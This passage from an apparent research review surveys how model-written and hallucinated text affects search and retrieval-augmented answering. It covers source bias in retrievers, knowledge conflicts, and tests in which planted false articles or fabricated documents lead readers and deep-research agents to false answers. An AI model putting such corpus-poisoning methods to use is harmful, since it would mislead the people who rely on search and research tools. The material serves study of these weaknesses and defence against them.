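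Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, especially if both were fairly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

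But retrieval weakens this protection, because a system with a search tool can answer questions that its model can't answer from memory. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, tested four small models on 2,391 questions from Natural Questions. Retrieved documents corrected the model's answer on 33 to 45% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 4 to 7%. The researchers made sure one of the five documents contained the answer, so the benefit would be smaller in ordinary use.

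The corrected questions are most at risk because the reader can answer them correctly only with a good passage. A similar model writing about them from memory would often get them wrong, which would put a false passage next to the good one. The reader would have no knowledge of its own to help it reject the false passage.

The worst result from 2023 suggests that false documents can be retrieved for questions the system was answering correctly. BM25 with GPT-3.5 started at 32.6% accuracy on news questions and lost 12.8 points, with a generated document retrieved for 49% of the questions. Even if none of those documents had helped, the formula could produce that loss only if e × f were about 0.8. That would happen if, for example, 90% of the documents were false and they spoiled 89% of the correct answers to the questions they were retrieved for.

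That is possible but seems extreme. More likely, the system had been doing better than average on the affected questions. When a question has distinctive words, BM25 can easily find a good article as well as the generated document.

### Articles written from search results

A model should produce fewer falsehoods when it has sources to work from, as in the content-farm test by Yu, Kim and Kim. They took questions from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, with ten web pages for each question. They prompted GPT-5-nano to act as a search optimisation specialist and write articles that included rare keywords from the pages. They then added the articles to each question's ten pages one at a time, up to 20.

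By the end, the articles made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results, whether BM25 or a language model did the ranking. The keywords probably helped them rank highly. Source bias, the tendency of retrievers to rank model-written text above human-written text of similar meaning, may have helped too. The articles also received 82 to 87% of the citations in the answers, but accuracy stayed near 68 to 70%. Accuracy was slightly higher when the articles were a third or half of the pool than at the start, but with 1,000 queries such small changes could easily be noise.

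The articles could raise accuracy only a little, even though they contained the right answer more often than the original pages did, because at the start the reader already had all ten original pages in its top ten. The articles could add only clearer wording and GPT-5-nano's own mistakes. Having sources presumably kept those mistakes fairly rare, so the articles were unlikely to lower accuracy much either.

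The result is therefore reassuring about content farms that rewrite search results, but much less so about documents written from memory. The cited evidence has also become less varied. Most of it now consists of rewrites of the same few pages, which is why the researchers call the situation "deceptively healthy".

In the test with deliberately falsified articles, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% when BM25 ranked the pages. It fell only from 68.4% to 67.9% when a language model ranked them, because the language model kept nearly all the falsified articles out of the top ten. The reader model hardly ever cited the falsified articles that BM25 ranked in the top ten, so any harm they did may have come from pushing out useful pages.

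### Adding model-written text on purpose

A company could also add model-written documents to its own files to make facts easier to find. Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, tried this with several kinds of text. To measure faithfulness, they calculated the percentage of sentences in each new document that followed from documents already in the collection, with a separate model as the judge. The strictest version of the measure requires a single relevant document to support the whole sentence. On 53 search queries from a 2021 benchmark, it gave these results:

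| How the model wrote the document | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 61.7% | 39.4% |
| From one relevant and one random document | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| From three relevant documents | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| By rewriting one relevant document | 96.7% | 90.8% |

A true document can score low, since it may contain a fact that no other page mentions. The relevant documents already in the collection scored only 54.6% when the researchers checked them against each other. By that standard, GPT-4 did quite well from memory and Llama 3 did badly. On a looser version of the measure, which allowed up to five supporting documents from a larger sample, GPT-4's documents from memory scored 92.0% and Llama 3's 76.3%, compared with 84.3% for existing documents.

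Human judges also rated all of the documents that the models wrote from memory for these queries as relevant, a higher share than for any other method. A check for relevance alone would therefore have accepted the least supported text. The row with the random document shows that sources are not enough if one of them is irrelevant.

Zur and colleagues added rewrites and summaries to Wikipedia and tested two models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, using BM25 to retrieve five passages per question. The added documents raised Llama 2's accuracy from 35.2% to between 50.3% and 57.3%, depending on the method, and Llama 3's from 38.3% to between 46.9% and 49.3%. Llama 3 scored 41.9% without retrieval, so retrieval lowered its accuracy with the original Wikipedia but raised it with the added documents.

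These gains are much larger than a real system would likely achieve. The researchers had no relevance ratings for these questions, so they chose source passages that contained the accepted answer, which a real system wouldn't have in advance. BM25 had ranked those passages sixth or lower, too low to reach the reader model, and the new documents brought many of the answers into the top five. The researchers also left out documents written from memory because of their low faithfulness, so the study has no direct equivalent of the GenRead test.

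Better wording probably explains little of the improvement. Ross and colleagues had Llama 3.3 paraphrase every paragraph of the retrieved documents, and 99% of the documents that had contained the answer still did. A reader model, Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 81.2% with the paraphrases and 81.3% with the originals. Its score fell to 60.7% with short extracts that kept the answer only 53% of the time. Clear wording seems to help these readers less than it helped the 2022 reader on TriviaQA, though the tests used different questions.

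Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, give a more realistic estimate of the gains because they tested their added passages on new questions. They selected training questions on which retrieval had improved the answer. For each question, a model merged the most useful passages into one short, encyclopedic passage without seeing the accepted answer. Adding these passages to Wikipedia improved accuracy in all 48 combinations of benchmark, retrieval method and model they tested, by 2.1 points on average. The gain was 3.0 points on Natural Questions and 4.8 on a fact-checking benchmark, but only 0.6 on a test of simple facts about people and things.

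Their method needs training questions with known answers, which a company may not have for its own files. Lu and colleagues also warn that the model may add hallucinated details to the passages it merges, and that the system may later retrieve those details. They keep the new passages in a separate index, so someone can inspect or remove them without changing the original documents.

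## Why do search systems rank model-written text highly?

Search systems rank model-written text highly mainly because much of it was written to answer a particular question and so matches it closely. Many dense retrievers also show source bias, ranking a model's version of a passage above a person's version with the same meaning. This bias is usually small. Neither effect depends on whether the text is true.

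### Relevance without truth

A retriever's score measures how well a passage matches a question. Developers train dense retrievers on questions paired with relevant passages, raising the score of each correct pair and lowering the scores of mismatched ones. The mismatched passages are rarely false versions of the relevant one, so the retriever learns little about telling the two apart.

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested this with a benchmark that gives an opening sentence and four continuations, one true and three with a single small error each. In one example, the true continuation says that a certain kind of British bill may have been known as a "Telegraph Bill", and a false one says "Wireless Bill". Retrievers typically picked the true continuation 25 to 35% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The language models they were built from picked it 60 to 70% of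 the time. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the original sentences could have been in those models' training data.

The best retriever ranked the true sentence above the false ones for 33.3% of questions. When the researchers added 996 sentences from other questions, it still ranked the true sentence first for 26.6%, about four-fifths as often. The retriever was therefore good at finding sentences on the right subject but barely better than chance at picking the true one. GPT-4.1 then reworded the true sentences to look less like the query, and the retriever's accuracy on the questions it had previously got right fell to about 30%. A true sentence can therefore rank below a false one just because the false one is worded more like the question.

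A large language model that ranks the documents itself can do better, as one did in the test by Yu, Kim and Kim. But running one on every document would be slow and expensive, so systems usually apply it only to a shortlist from a cheaper retriever.

### Pages made for a question

Both kinds of retriever tend to rank GenRead documents highly. A GenRead document shares many words with the question, which raises its BM25 score, and it states an answer directly, which is close to what dense retrievers are trained to find. An encyclopedia article might mention the same fact only in passing.

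A person who wrote a page to answer the same question would get this advantage too, but a model can write such pages for thousands of questions in an afternoon. To measure source bias separately, researchers have to compare texts that answer the question equally well.

### The first test of source bias

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 2 to rewrite every passage in two collections, scientific abstracts (SciFact) and Wikipedia pages (NQ320K). The prompt, "Please rewrite the following text:", didn't include the questions, so the rewrites couldn't be tailored to them. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs of original and rewritten passages from each collection, without knowing which was which, and judged 98 to 100% of the pairs equally relevant.

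The researchers then put both versions in the same corpus and ran the original questions. The table shows roughly how often, as a percentage of questions, each version of a relevant passage came first:

| Retriever | SciFact, human | SciFact, model | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word-based) | 22.0 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| BM25 (word-based) | 26.7 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
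| ANCE (dense) | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| BERM (dense) | 16.3 | 23.7 | 18.6 | 31.6 |
| TAS-B (dense) | 20.0 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Contriever (dense) | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |

All four dense retrievers put the model's version first more often, while the two word-based ones did the opposite. The researchers summarised each result as a relative difference:

Relative Δ = (human score − model score) / (average of the two) × 100%

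On SciFact, ANCE scored 15.3 for human-written text and 24.7 for model-written text, a difference of −47% relative to their mean of 20.0. A negative number means that model text ranks higher. The effect was larger for rerankers, which reorder a shortlist. One reranker, monoT5, had a difference of −67% on passages that BM25 had retrieved.

These figures are for first place only. Over the top five results, ANCE's difference on SciFact shrank to −14%. A reader model that receives five or ten passages will often get both versions, so source bias probably affects it less than it affects a person who clicks on the first result.

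Dai and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding a penalty during training whenever the rewrite scored higher than the original. A moderate penalty changed ANCE's bias from −47% to +15%, but the strongest one changed it to +135%, a much larger bias in favor of the originals.

### Is predictable text the cause?

One explanation is that retrievers give higher scores to text that a language model finds predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of N words or word pieces,

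perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ))

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each one in context. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Model-written text usually has low perplexity, because a model tends to pick probable words.

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Passages written at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

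The researchers also tried to show that perplexity causes the higher scores. They used a two-step regression, which first predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, then relates the retriever's score to that prediction. The estimated effect was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and statistically significant in ten of those. But the first step has only one input with two possible values, so the estimate reduces to

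effect = (average score of model text − average score of human text) / (average perplexity of model text − average perplexity of human text)

The regression attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, even if part of it comes from something else, such as model text being better organised.

Their theoretical argument is that many retrievers start out as language models trained to fill in missing words. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

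∂L_retrieval/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L_language/∂d

Here d is the passage's numerical representation, the two L's are the errors that training is meant to reduce, and K is a table of positive numbers used for entry-by-entry multiplication. A small change to d that makes the words easier to predict would also raise the passage's relevance score. The proof assumes, among other things, that training for retrieval doesn't change how the representation relates to the word predictions, an assumption that may not hold in practice.

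The proposed fix estimates the effect of perplexity from only 128 training examples and subtracts it from each score. On one set of web searches, this changed TAS-B's bias over the top three results from −49% to −10% without lowering accuracy. On a set of scientific papers, where TAS-B started with almost no bias, the same correction produced a bias of +23% towards human text.

### What fine-tuning does

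All four dense retrievers in the 2023 test had been through fine-tuning on MS MARCO, the search benchmark. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, pointed out that the bias could therefore come from this data. They compared retrievers that had learned without human relevance labels with versions fine-tuned on MS MARCO, using the same passages as the 2023 test. These are the relative differences for first place:

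| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before fine-tuning, four of the eight results favoured model text. Afterwards, seven did. Xion and Nejdl call this a consistent shift towards model text, but three of the eight results moved towards human text.

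Fine-tuning also made the two AugTriever models much worse at finding relevant passages. Hybrid-All ranked the human version first for about 9 of the 300 SciFact questions and the model version first for about 19, which produces its figure of −71.4. The Contriever result is more convincing because the fine-tuned Contriever still worked well.

A search system's preference for human or model text can depend on its training data. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned Contriever on human-written passages from Natural Questions, it ranked human text far higher than model text (+96.4). Fine-tuning it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages made it rank model text higher (−49.7).

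In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They subtracted model text's share of the top five places from human text's share, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers that had learned mainly from relevance labels favoured model text on every dataset, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. On Natural Questions, TAS-B scored −0.078, which means model text got about 54% of the weighted share and human text about 46%.

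They also fine-tuned three retrievers on MS MARCO. Human text had the larger share in 26 of 42 combinations before fine-tuning and in only three afterwards.

### What the labels reward

Huang, Bi and colleagues think the relevance labels are the cause. In MS MARCO, the passages people marked relevant have lower perplexity on average than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer, more specific words. Model-written text differs from human-written text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to recognise relevant passages partly by their style will therefore also score model-written text higher.

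To test this, they changed only the wrong passages used to train the retriever. When the wrong passages were ones marked relevant to other questions, their style was similar to that of the right passages, and the average bias was −0.023. When they came from a search of the whole collection, the bias was −0.109. This is good evidence for their explanation, but the second kind of wrong passage is also harder to tell from the right one, so style wasn't the only thing that changed. The less biased retriever was also less accurate.

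Their other remedy needs no retraining. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of model-written and human-written versions, then removed that component from every passage's vector. Across five datasets, this reduced ANCE's average bias from −0.093 to −0.009, but TAS-B's only from −0.150 to −0.098.

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, support the labels explanation with an experiment. They added the marker "[X]", which had nothing to do with any question, to the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on this data had more trouble finding relevant documents without the marker. BM25, which learns nothing from labels, showed no such effect.

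In real training data, a certain kind of writing seems to act as the marker. Valentini and colleagues found that documents labelled relevant tend to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or very technical documents often have no label. They studied kinds of document, not kinds of author, but a background document written by a language model is usually a summary of this type.

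### Can the findings be reconciled?

The evidence on perplexity looks contradictory. Wang and colleagues found correlations stronger than −0.8, but Xion and Nejdl found almost no connection when they compared the two versions of each passage. On SciFact, Contriever gave the higher score to the version with lower perplexity in 42.2% of pairs before fine-tuning and 46.1% afterwards, compared with 50% expected by chance. Huang, Bi and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million question-passage pairs.

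All of these numbers can be right. Wang and colleagues averaged over many passages at each temperature, which hides the differences between individual passages. The 57.6 million pairs include passages on different topics, so the match in meaning would outweigh any effect of style. The studies also measured perplexity with different models: BERT, the retriever's own network and Llama 3.

The studies disagree about whether the bias is inherent. Wang and colleagues describe it as inherent to retrievers built from language models. But Contriever, which is built from a language model, ranked human text higher on both of Xion and Nejdl's datasets until it was fine-tuned. Relevance labels are probably a major cause of the bias, and low perplexity is probably one of several traits that retrievers incidentally learn to favor from those labels.

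Relevance labels don't fully explain this preference. Natural Questions has them too, yet fine-tuning on its human-written passages led to a strong preference for human text. A retriever may also learn the general style of its training text, regardless of which passages are labelled relevant.

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from differences in measurement. The 2023 test and Xion and Nejdl's both used NDCG, a measure that gives credit only for documents labelled relevant. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that NDCG can suggest an advantage for model text even when human text fills six of the top ten places. But before fine-tuning, Contriever and E5 showed a preference in the same direction under both measures on SciFact and Natural Questions.

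### BM25 and other word-based retrievers

Huang, Chen and colleagues also examined why BM25 and three other word-based formulas rank human text higher. They had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the questions. All four formulas favoured human text on every dataset with the original questions, but this advantage shrank or reversed with GPT-4's questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean an advantage for human text, BM25's score fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on questions from community forums and from 0.042 to −0.035 on scientific papers.

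The reason is that people and models choose different words. Models often write "significant" where people write "important", and "typically" where people write "mostly". A person's question therefore shares more words with a person's page. For one of the formulas, which scores a passage by how likely its words are to produce the question, the researchers prove that

average score ≤ constant − KL(P_Q ‖ P_D)

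P_Q and P_D are the word frequencies in the questions and the documents, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much they differ. The smaller the divergence, the higher the average score can be. Across the datasets, the difference in this divergence between human and model text predicted which ranked higher, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for the four formulas.

BM25 doesn't inherently rank human-written text higher. It appears to do so only when people write the questions, and AI agents now often write their own search queries.

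The same pattern appears in text that isn't a rewrite. The researchers took questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered and put one answer of each kind in the corpus. BM25 and the other three formulas ranked the human answers higher (+0.15 for BM25). Both answers were written for the question, so being written by a model gave no advantage here.

### What this means for a false document

A close match to the question probably does more than source bias to raise a false document's rank. BM25 tends to rank human text above model-written text with the same meaning, yet on the 2023 news questions it retrieved GenRead documents about twice as often as DPR did. Source bias is also a preference between two versions of the same statement, and a hallucination usually has no human-written version. A small preference for model-written style could still put a hallucination ahead of a true page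 that matches the question about equally well.

Removing source bias wouldn't make a retriever better at detecting errors. It would lower the rank of accurate model-written pages along with false ones, and do nothing about false pages written by people.

The closest test on false text concerns news recommendation, where a system ranks stories by what a user has read before, not by how well they match a question. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) started with equal numbers of real and fake stories, all written by people. One recommender gave real stories 56.6% of the top five places. That share fell to 53.2% after the researchers added Llama 3.1's paraphrases of every story to the list, and to 49.8% when the model instead rewrote the fake stories to be "more convincing".

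That last comparison favoured the fake stories, because the real ones were only plainly paraphrased. With equal treatment, real stories lost some of their lead but kept most of the top places. The fake stories also began as deliberate falsehoods written by people, so the results may not apply to hallucinations.

No study seems to have tested source bias on hallucinated text in a search system. A direct test would need four versions of each passage, a true one and a false one in human wording and the same pair in model wording. It would show whether a model's style raises the ranking of false statements as much as true ones. The style probably does, because retrievers are poor at telling true statements from false ones.

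## When does an answering model accept a false passage?

An answering model usually accepts a false passage if the text is fluent and nothing else it retrieved contradicts it. Models are more likely to reject a false passage when they can answer the question correctly without it, but this helps less than one might expect, and models with similar knowledge differ widely. In a 2026 test that gave five models false articles on exam questions, the most resistant model answered 75% of the questions correctly and the least resistant answered 27%. Researchers planted the falsehoods in nearly all of these experiments, so the results don't show how often models retrieve false passages.

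### What a model learned and what it reads

A model that answers from retrieved text uses both the passages in its prompt and the facts it learned in training, called its parametric knowledge. Disagreements within this information are called knowledge conflicts, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts what the model learned. In an inter-context conflict, the retrieved passages contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so its answer changes when someone rephrases the question.

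Early experiments gave mixed results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. When researchers swapped a name in a true passage, models often still answered from what they had learned. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were too clumsy. One edited passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting false answers, such as one that called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and described its royal palace.

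*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time when given no other passage. In an earlier study, which made passages false by swapping names, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues supplied passages supporting both the false answer and the model's original answer, models tended to keep their original answer.

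Jeripity Venkata also tested newer models on 450 questions about films, books and people, with one false sentence in front of each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98 to 99% of the time. In another version, the prompt first gave the model its own earlier answer. With this reminder, Claude still gave the false answer on 93% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own, and GPT-5.5 did so on 98%.

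These figures probably overstate how easily such a sentence misleads a model, because someone who writes a sentence and then asks about it seems to want an answer based on it. When told to use their own knowledge instead, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer only 6 to 8% of the time, although DeepSeek V3 still gave it 71% of the time. Most of these models could therefore still produce the original answer, and the prompt had a large effect on whether they did.

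### Plausible errors and unsure models

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how the size of an error affects whether a model accepts it. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. Six models answered every question without the document, with the original document and with altered versions of it. For most of the numerical questions, the altered value ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. A name like "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

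The first two columns below cover cases where the model was right on its own and the document was wrong. The last covers cases where the document was right and the model was wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Kept its right answer | Adopted the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
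| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones about twice as often as Claude 3 Opus did. A model can therefore resist false text without rejecting more true text.

The table also gives values for the earlier break-even formula. A false document turned 67% of GPT-4o's right answers wrong (*f*), including cases where it gave some third answer, and a true document corrected 90% of its wrong ones (*t*). GPT-4o got 47% of the questions right from memory. At these rates, retrieving a single document does more good than harm unless more than about 60% of the retrieved documents are false. This assumes that false documents are spread evenly across questions and that their errors are as varied as those in this test, which ranged from slight to absurd.

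The further an altered value in a document was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted 45 mg when a document listed that dose, but answered 20 mg when the document listed 3 mg or 300 mg.

The model's confidence in its own answer had a weaker effect. Wu and colleagues estimated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of that answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the chance that the model adopted the document's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The model often adopted the document's answer even when it was almost certain of its own.

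Models also tend to accept false passages more often when the subject is obscure. When Jeripity Venkata let Claude answer first and then introduced the false sentence as a new source, Claude changed its answer on 95% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most famous. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is surprising, since a model has often seen several versions of such a fact and might be expected to defer to a document.

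### Which models resist

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared five more recent models as readers. Their RAGStress benchmark has four kinds of corruption. Factual corruption swaps the correct answer for a plausible wrong one, contradiction adds a claim that a wrong answer is correct, numeric typos change figures, and "relevance poisoning" replaces content with filler on the same topic. Each kind comes in subtle, moderate and obvious versions.

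The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities where there are several. In the last column, the search covered correct and corrupted articles together.

| Reader | No retrieval | Correct articles | Factual corruption | Contradiction | All articles mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
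| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

The correct articles made the exam answers almost obvious, so accuracy without retrieval is a fairer baseline than accuracy with those articles. Compared with that baseline, factual corruption lowered accuracy by about 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53 points for Qwen3, even though Qwen3 answered more questions correctly without retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy without retrieval but still lost 34 points, so resisting false text appears to be a separate skill from knowing the facts.

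It isn't clear why Opus 4.6 did so much better. Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the articles, which could have made their falsehoods easier or harder for other Claude models to reject. But Sonnet 4 is also a Claude model, so that can't be the whole reason.

The severity of factual corruption changed accuracy by at most three points for any model, which seems to conflict with *ClashEval*. The results probably differ because every wrong answer here came from the exam's own multiple-choice options. Even an "obvious" error was therefore one that an examiner had thought believable, unlike an absurd answer such as *ClashEval*'s "Blob Lawnface". In addition, no human readers checked the severity labels.

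Typos and filler did much less damage, with average scores between 89% and 99%. Llama 3.1 8B got 42% right with no articles and 94% with the filler articles, so those articles must still have revealed most of the answers. The contradictory articles probably did too, since Opus 4.6 scored higher with them than with no articles. These results therefore don't really support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that models find irrelevant text easier to discard than fluent misinformation.

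Factual corruption is therefore the best test here of a plainly false passage, but it is a harsh one. The search was limited to articles with a single kind and severity of corruption, and each question had only one such article, so the answering model received no correct article on its question. When the index included all versions, every model did far better, even though about 79% of the retrieved passages had some corruption. Some retrieved passages were correct, and many of the corrupted ones still contained the right answer.

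### A true passage next to a hallucinated one

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) is unusual because it uses naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones. The researchers used the GenRead prompt to generate passages with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, limiting their length to match ordinary Wikipedia passages. Each model then received one generated and one retrieved passage per question, in random order. The researchers kept only questions for which exactly one of the two passages had led the model to the right answer.

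On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91% of questions correctly when the generated passage was the correct one, and 18% when the retrieved passage was the correct one. The other models showed the same pattern. Some generated passages counted as wrong may have been correct, since the benchmark's answer lists omit some correct answers, but probably too few to explain such a large difference.

Favouring the generated text was a reasonable strategy for GPT-4, because its own passage was the correct one for 59% of these questions. Always following that passage would therefore have scored 59%. GPT-4 scored about 61%, so it was barely able to detect when the other passage was correct.

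GPT-3.5 preferred generated text even when the text didn't match what the model already knew, which suggests that such a match doesn't fully explain the preference. The researchers tested this on questions for which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. It gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 13% of the time, and its own answer less than 1% of the time. The preference also held for passages that other models had written, though it was usually stronger for a model's own.

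The researchers found better support for two other explanations. One is that generated passages are more similar to the question. On one set, their word overlap with it averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for retrieved passages. The larger this difference was, the more the models favoured the generated text. Similarity to the question helps a hallucinated passage rank highly in retrieval, and it also seems to make the answering model more likely to favour that passage.

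Generated passages are complete, while retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of about 100 words. With complete generated passages, GPT-3.5 chose the generated answer about seven times as often as the retrieved one on Natural Questions. When longer generated documents were cut to the same length instead, the ratio fell to about three. It made little difference whether the cut came mid-sentence or at the end of a sentence, so the ratio probably fell because the passages had lost the rest of their explanation.

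### How many false passages does it take?

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, varied the number of false passages for a small system built on Llama 3.1 8B. It always read three passages, and simple rules changed places or numbers in some of them or inserted a "not". The table shows the results by the number of passages actually altered:

| Altered passages out of three | Fooled | Repeated the false detail | Declined to answer |
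|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

"Fooled" means the system answered correctly with the original passages but failed with the altered ones, even if it failed by replying "Not enough information". The other two columns cover all runs, including those where the system was already wrong with the original passages. Llama repeated the planted detail in fewer than a quarter of runs at every level, so much of the damage came from Llama no longer giving answers it had given before.

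The prompt helps explain this, because it allowed answers only from the supplied passages. With three irrelevant passages, Llama declined every question, although it got 84% right when it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and the plausible range for three altered passages runs from 52% to 92%. Accuracy clearly falls as more passages are false, but the exact figures could be quite different in another system.

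Each altered passage in this test replaced a true one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) avoided this by keeping two correct documents and adding one to three false ones, and accuracy still fell as the number of false documents increased. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), models often sided with three unreliable sources against one authoritative source. Models could likewise give more weight to a claim because several websites copied it from each other.

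Adding related passages can also make a model less likely to accept a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, the share of cases in which GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the false one fell from 58% to 38%. For Claude 3 Opus, the share fell only from 29% to 24%, and the model also became less likely to use a correct document, down from 90% to 78%.

### Models that can search for more evidence

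Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether models with a search tool look for a second source before accepting a claim. They generated four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In half of the runs, they put one false article, with made-up studies or statistics, at the top of the first search results. The true articles remained available, and models could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

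With the false article present, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for the older reasoning model o3, and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.5 times per question without the article and 6.6 times with it, so the contradiction prompted almost no extra checking. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. Accuracy among people with the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, in a small sample from one of the four webs.

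Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that search repeatedly and then write a long report. They ran two open-source agents, each with three different models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, DeepSeek-V4 Pro made up a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. No report reached that conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did when the search results included just one of them.

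Adding more false documents hardly changed the share for the open-source agents, which peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, it rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off. The number of documents may matter less for the open-source agents because little on the web contradicts an invented finding, so the first document may be enough for them to accept it.

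Presentation had a larger effect. With three documents, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing mattered even more. Agents adopted the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents arrived at the start, and 85.5% of the time when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that still has research to do may find information that displaces the false claim.

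Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top search result, but they tested only that position. When Zhu and colleagues moved the false documents down the list, the average for the agents they tested changed by less than two points. A document's content therefore seems to matter more than its rank, at least for agents that read many results.

The agents' models could often spot the falsehoods. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all judged false when asked to check them. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was one of the five, yet both agents adopted the false conclusion in at least 60% of reports when they ran on it. It usually didn't check the false documents that turned up during research.

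### Are real hallucinations easier to resist?

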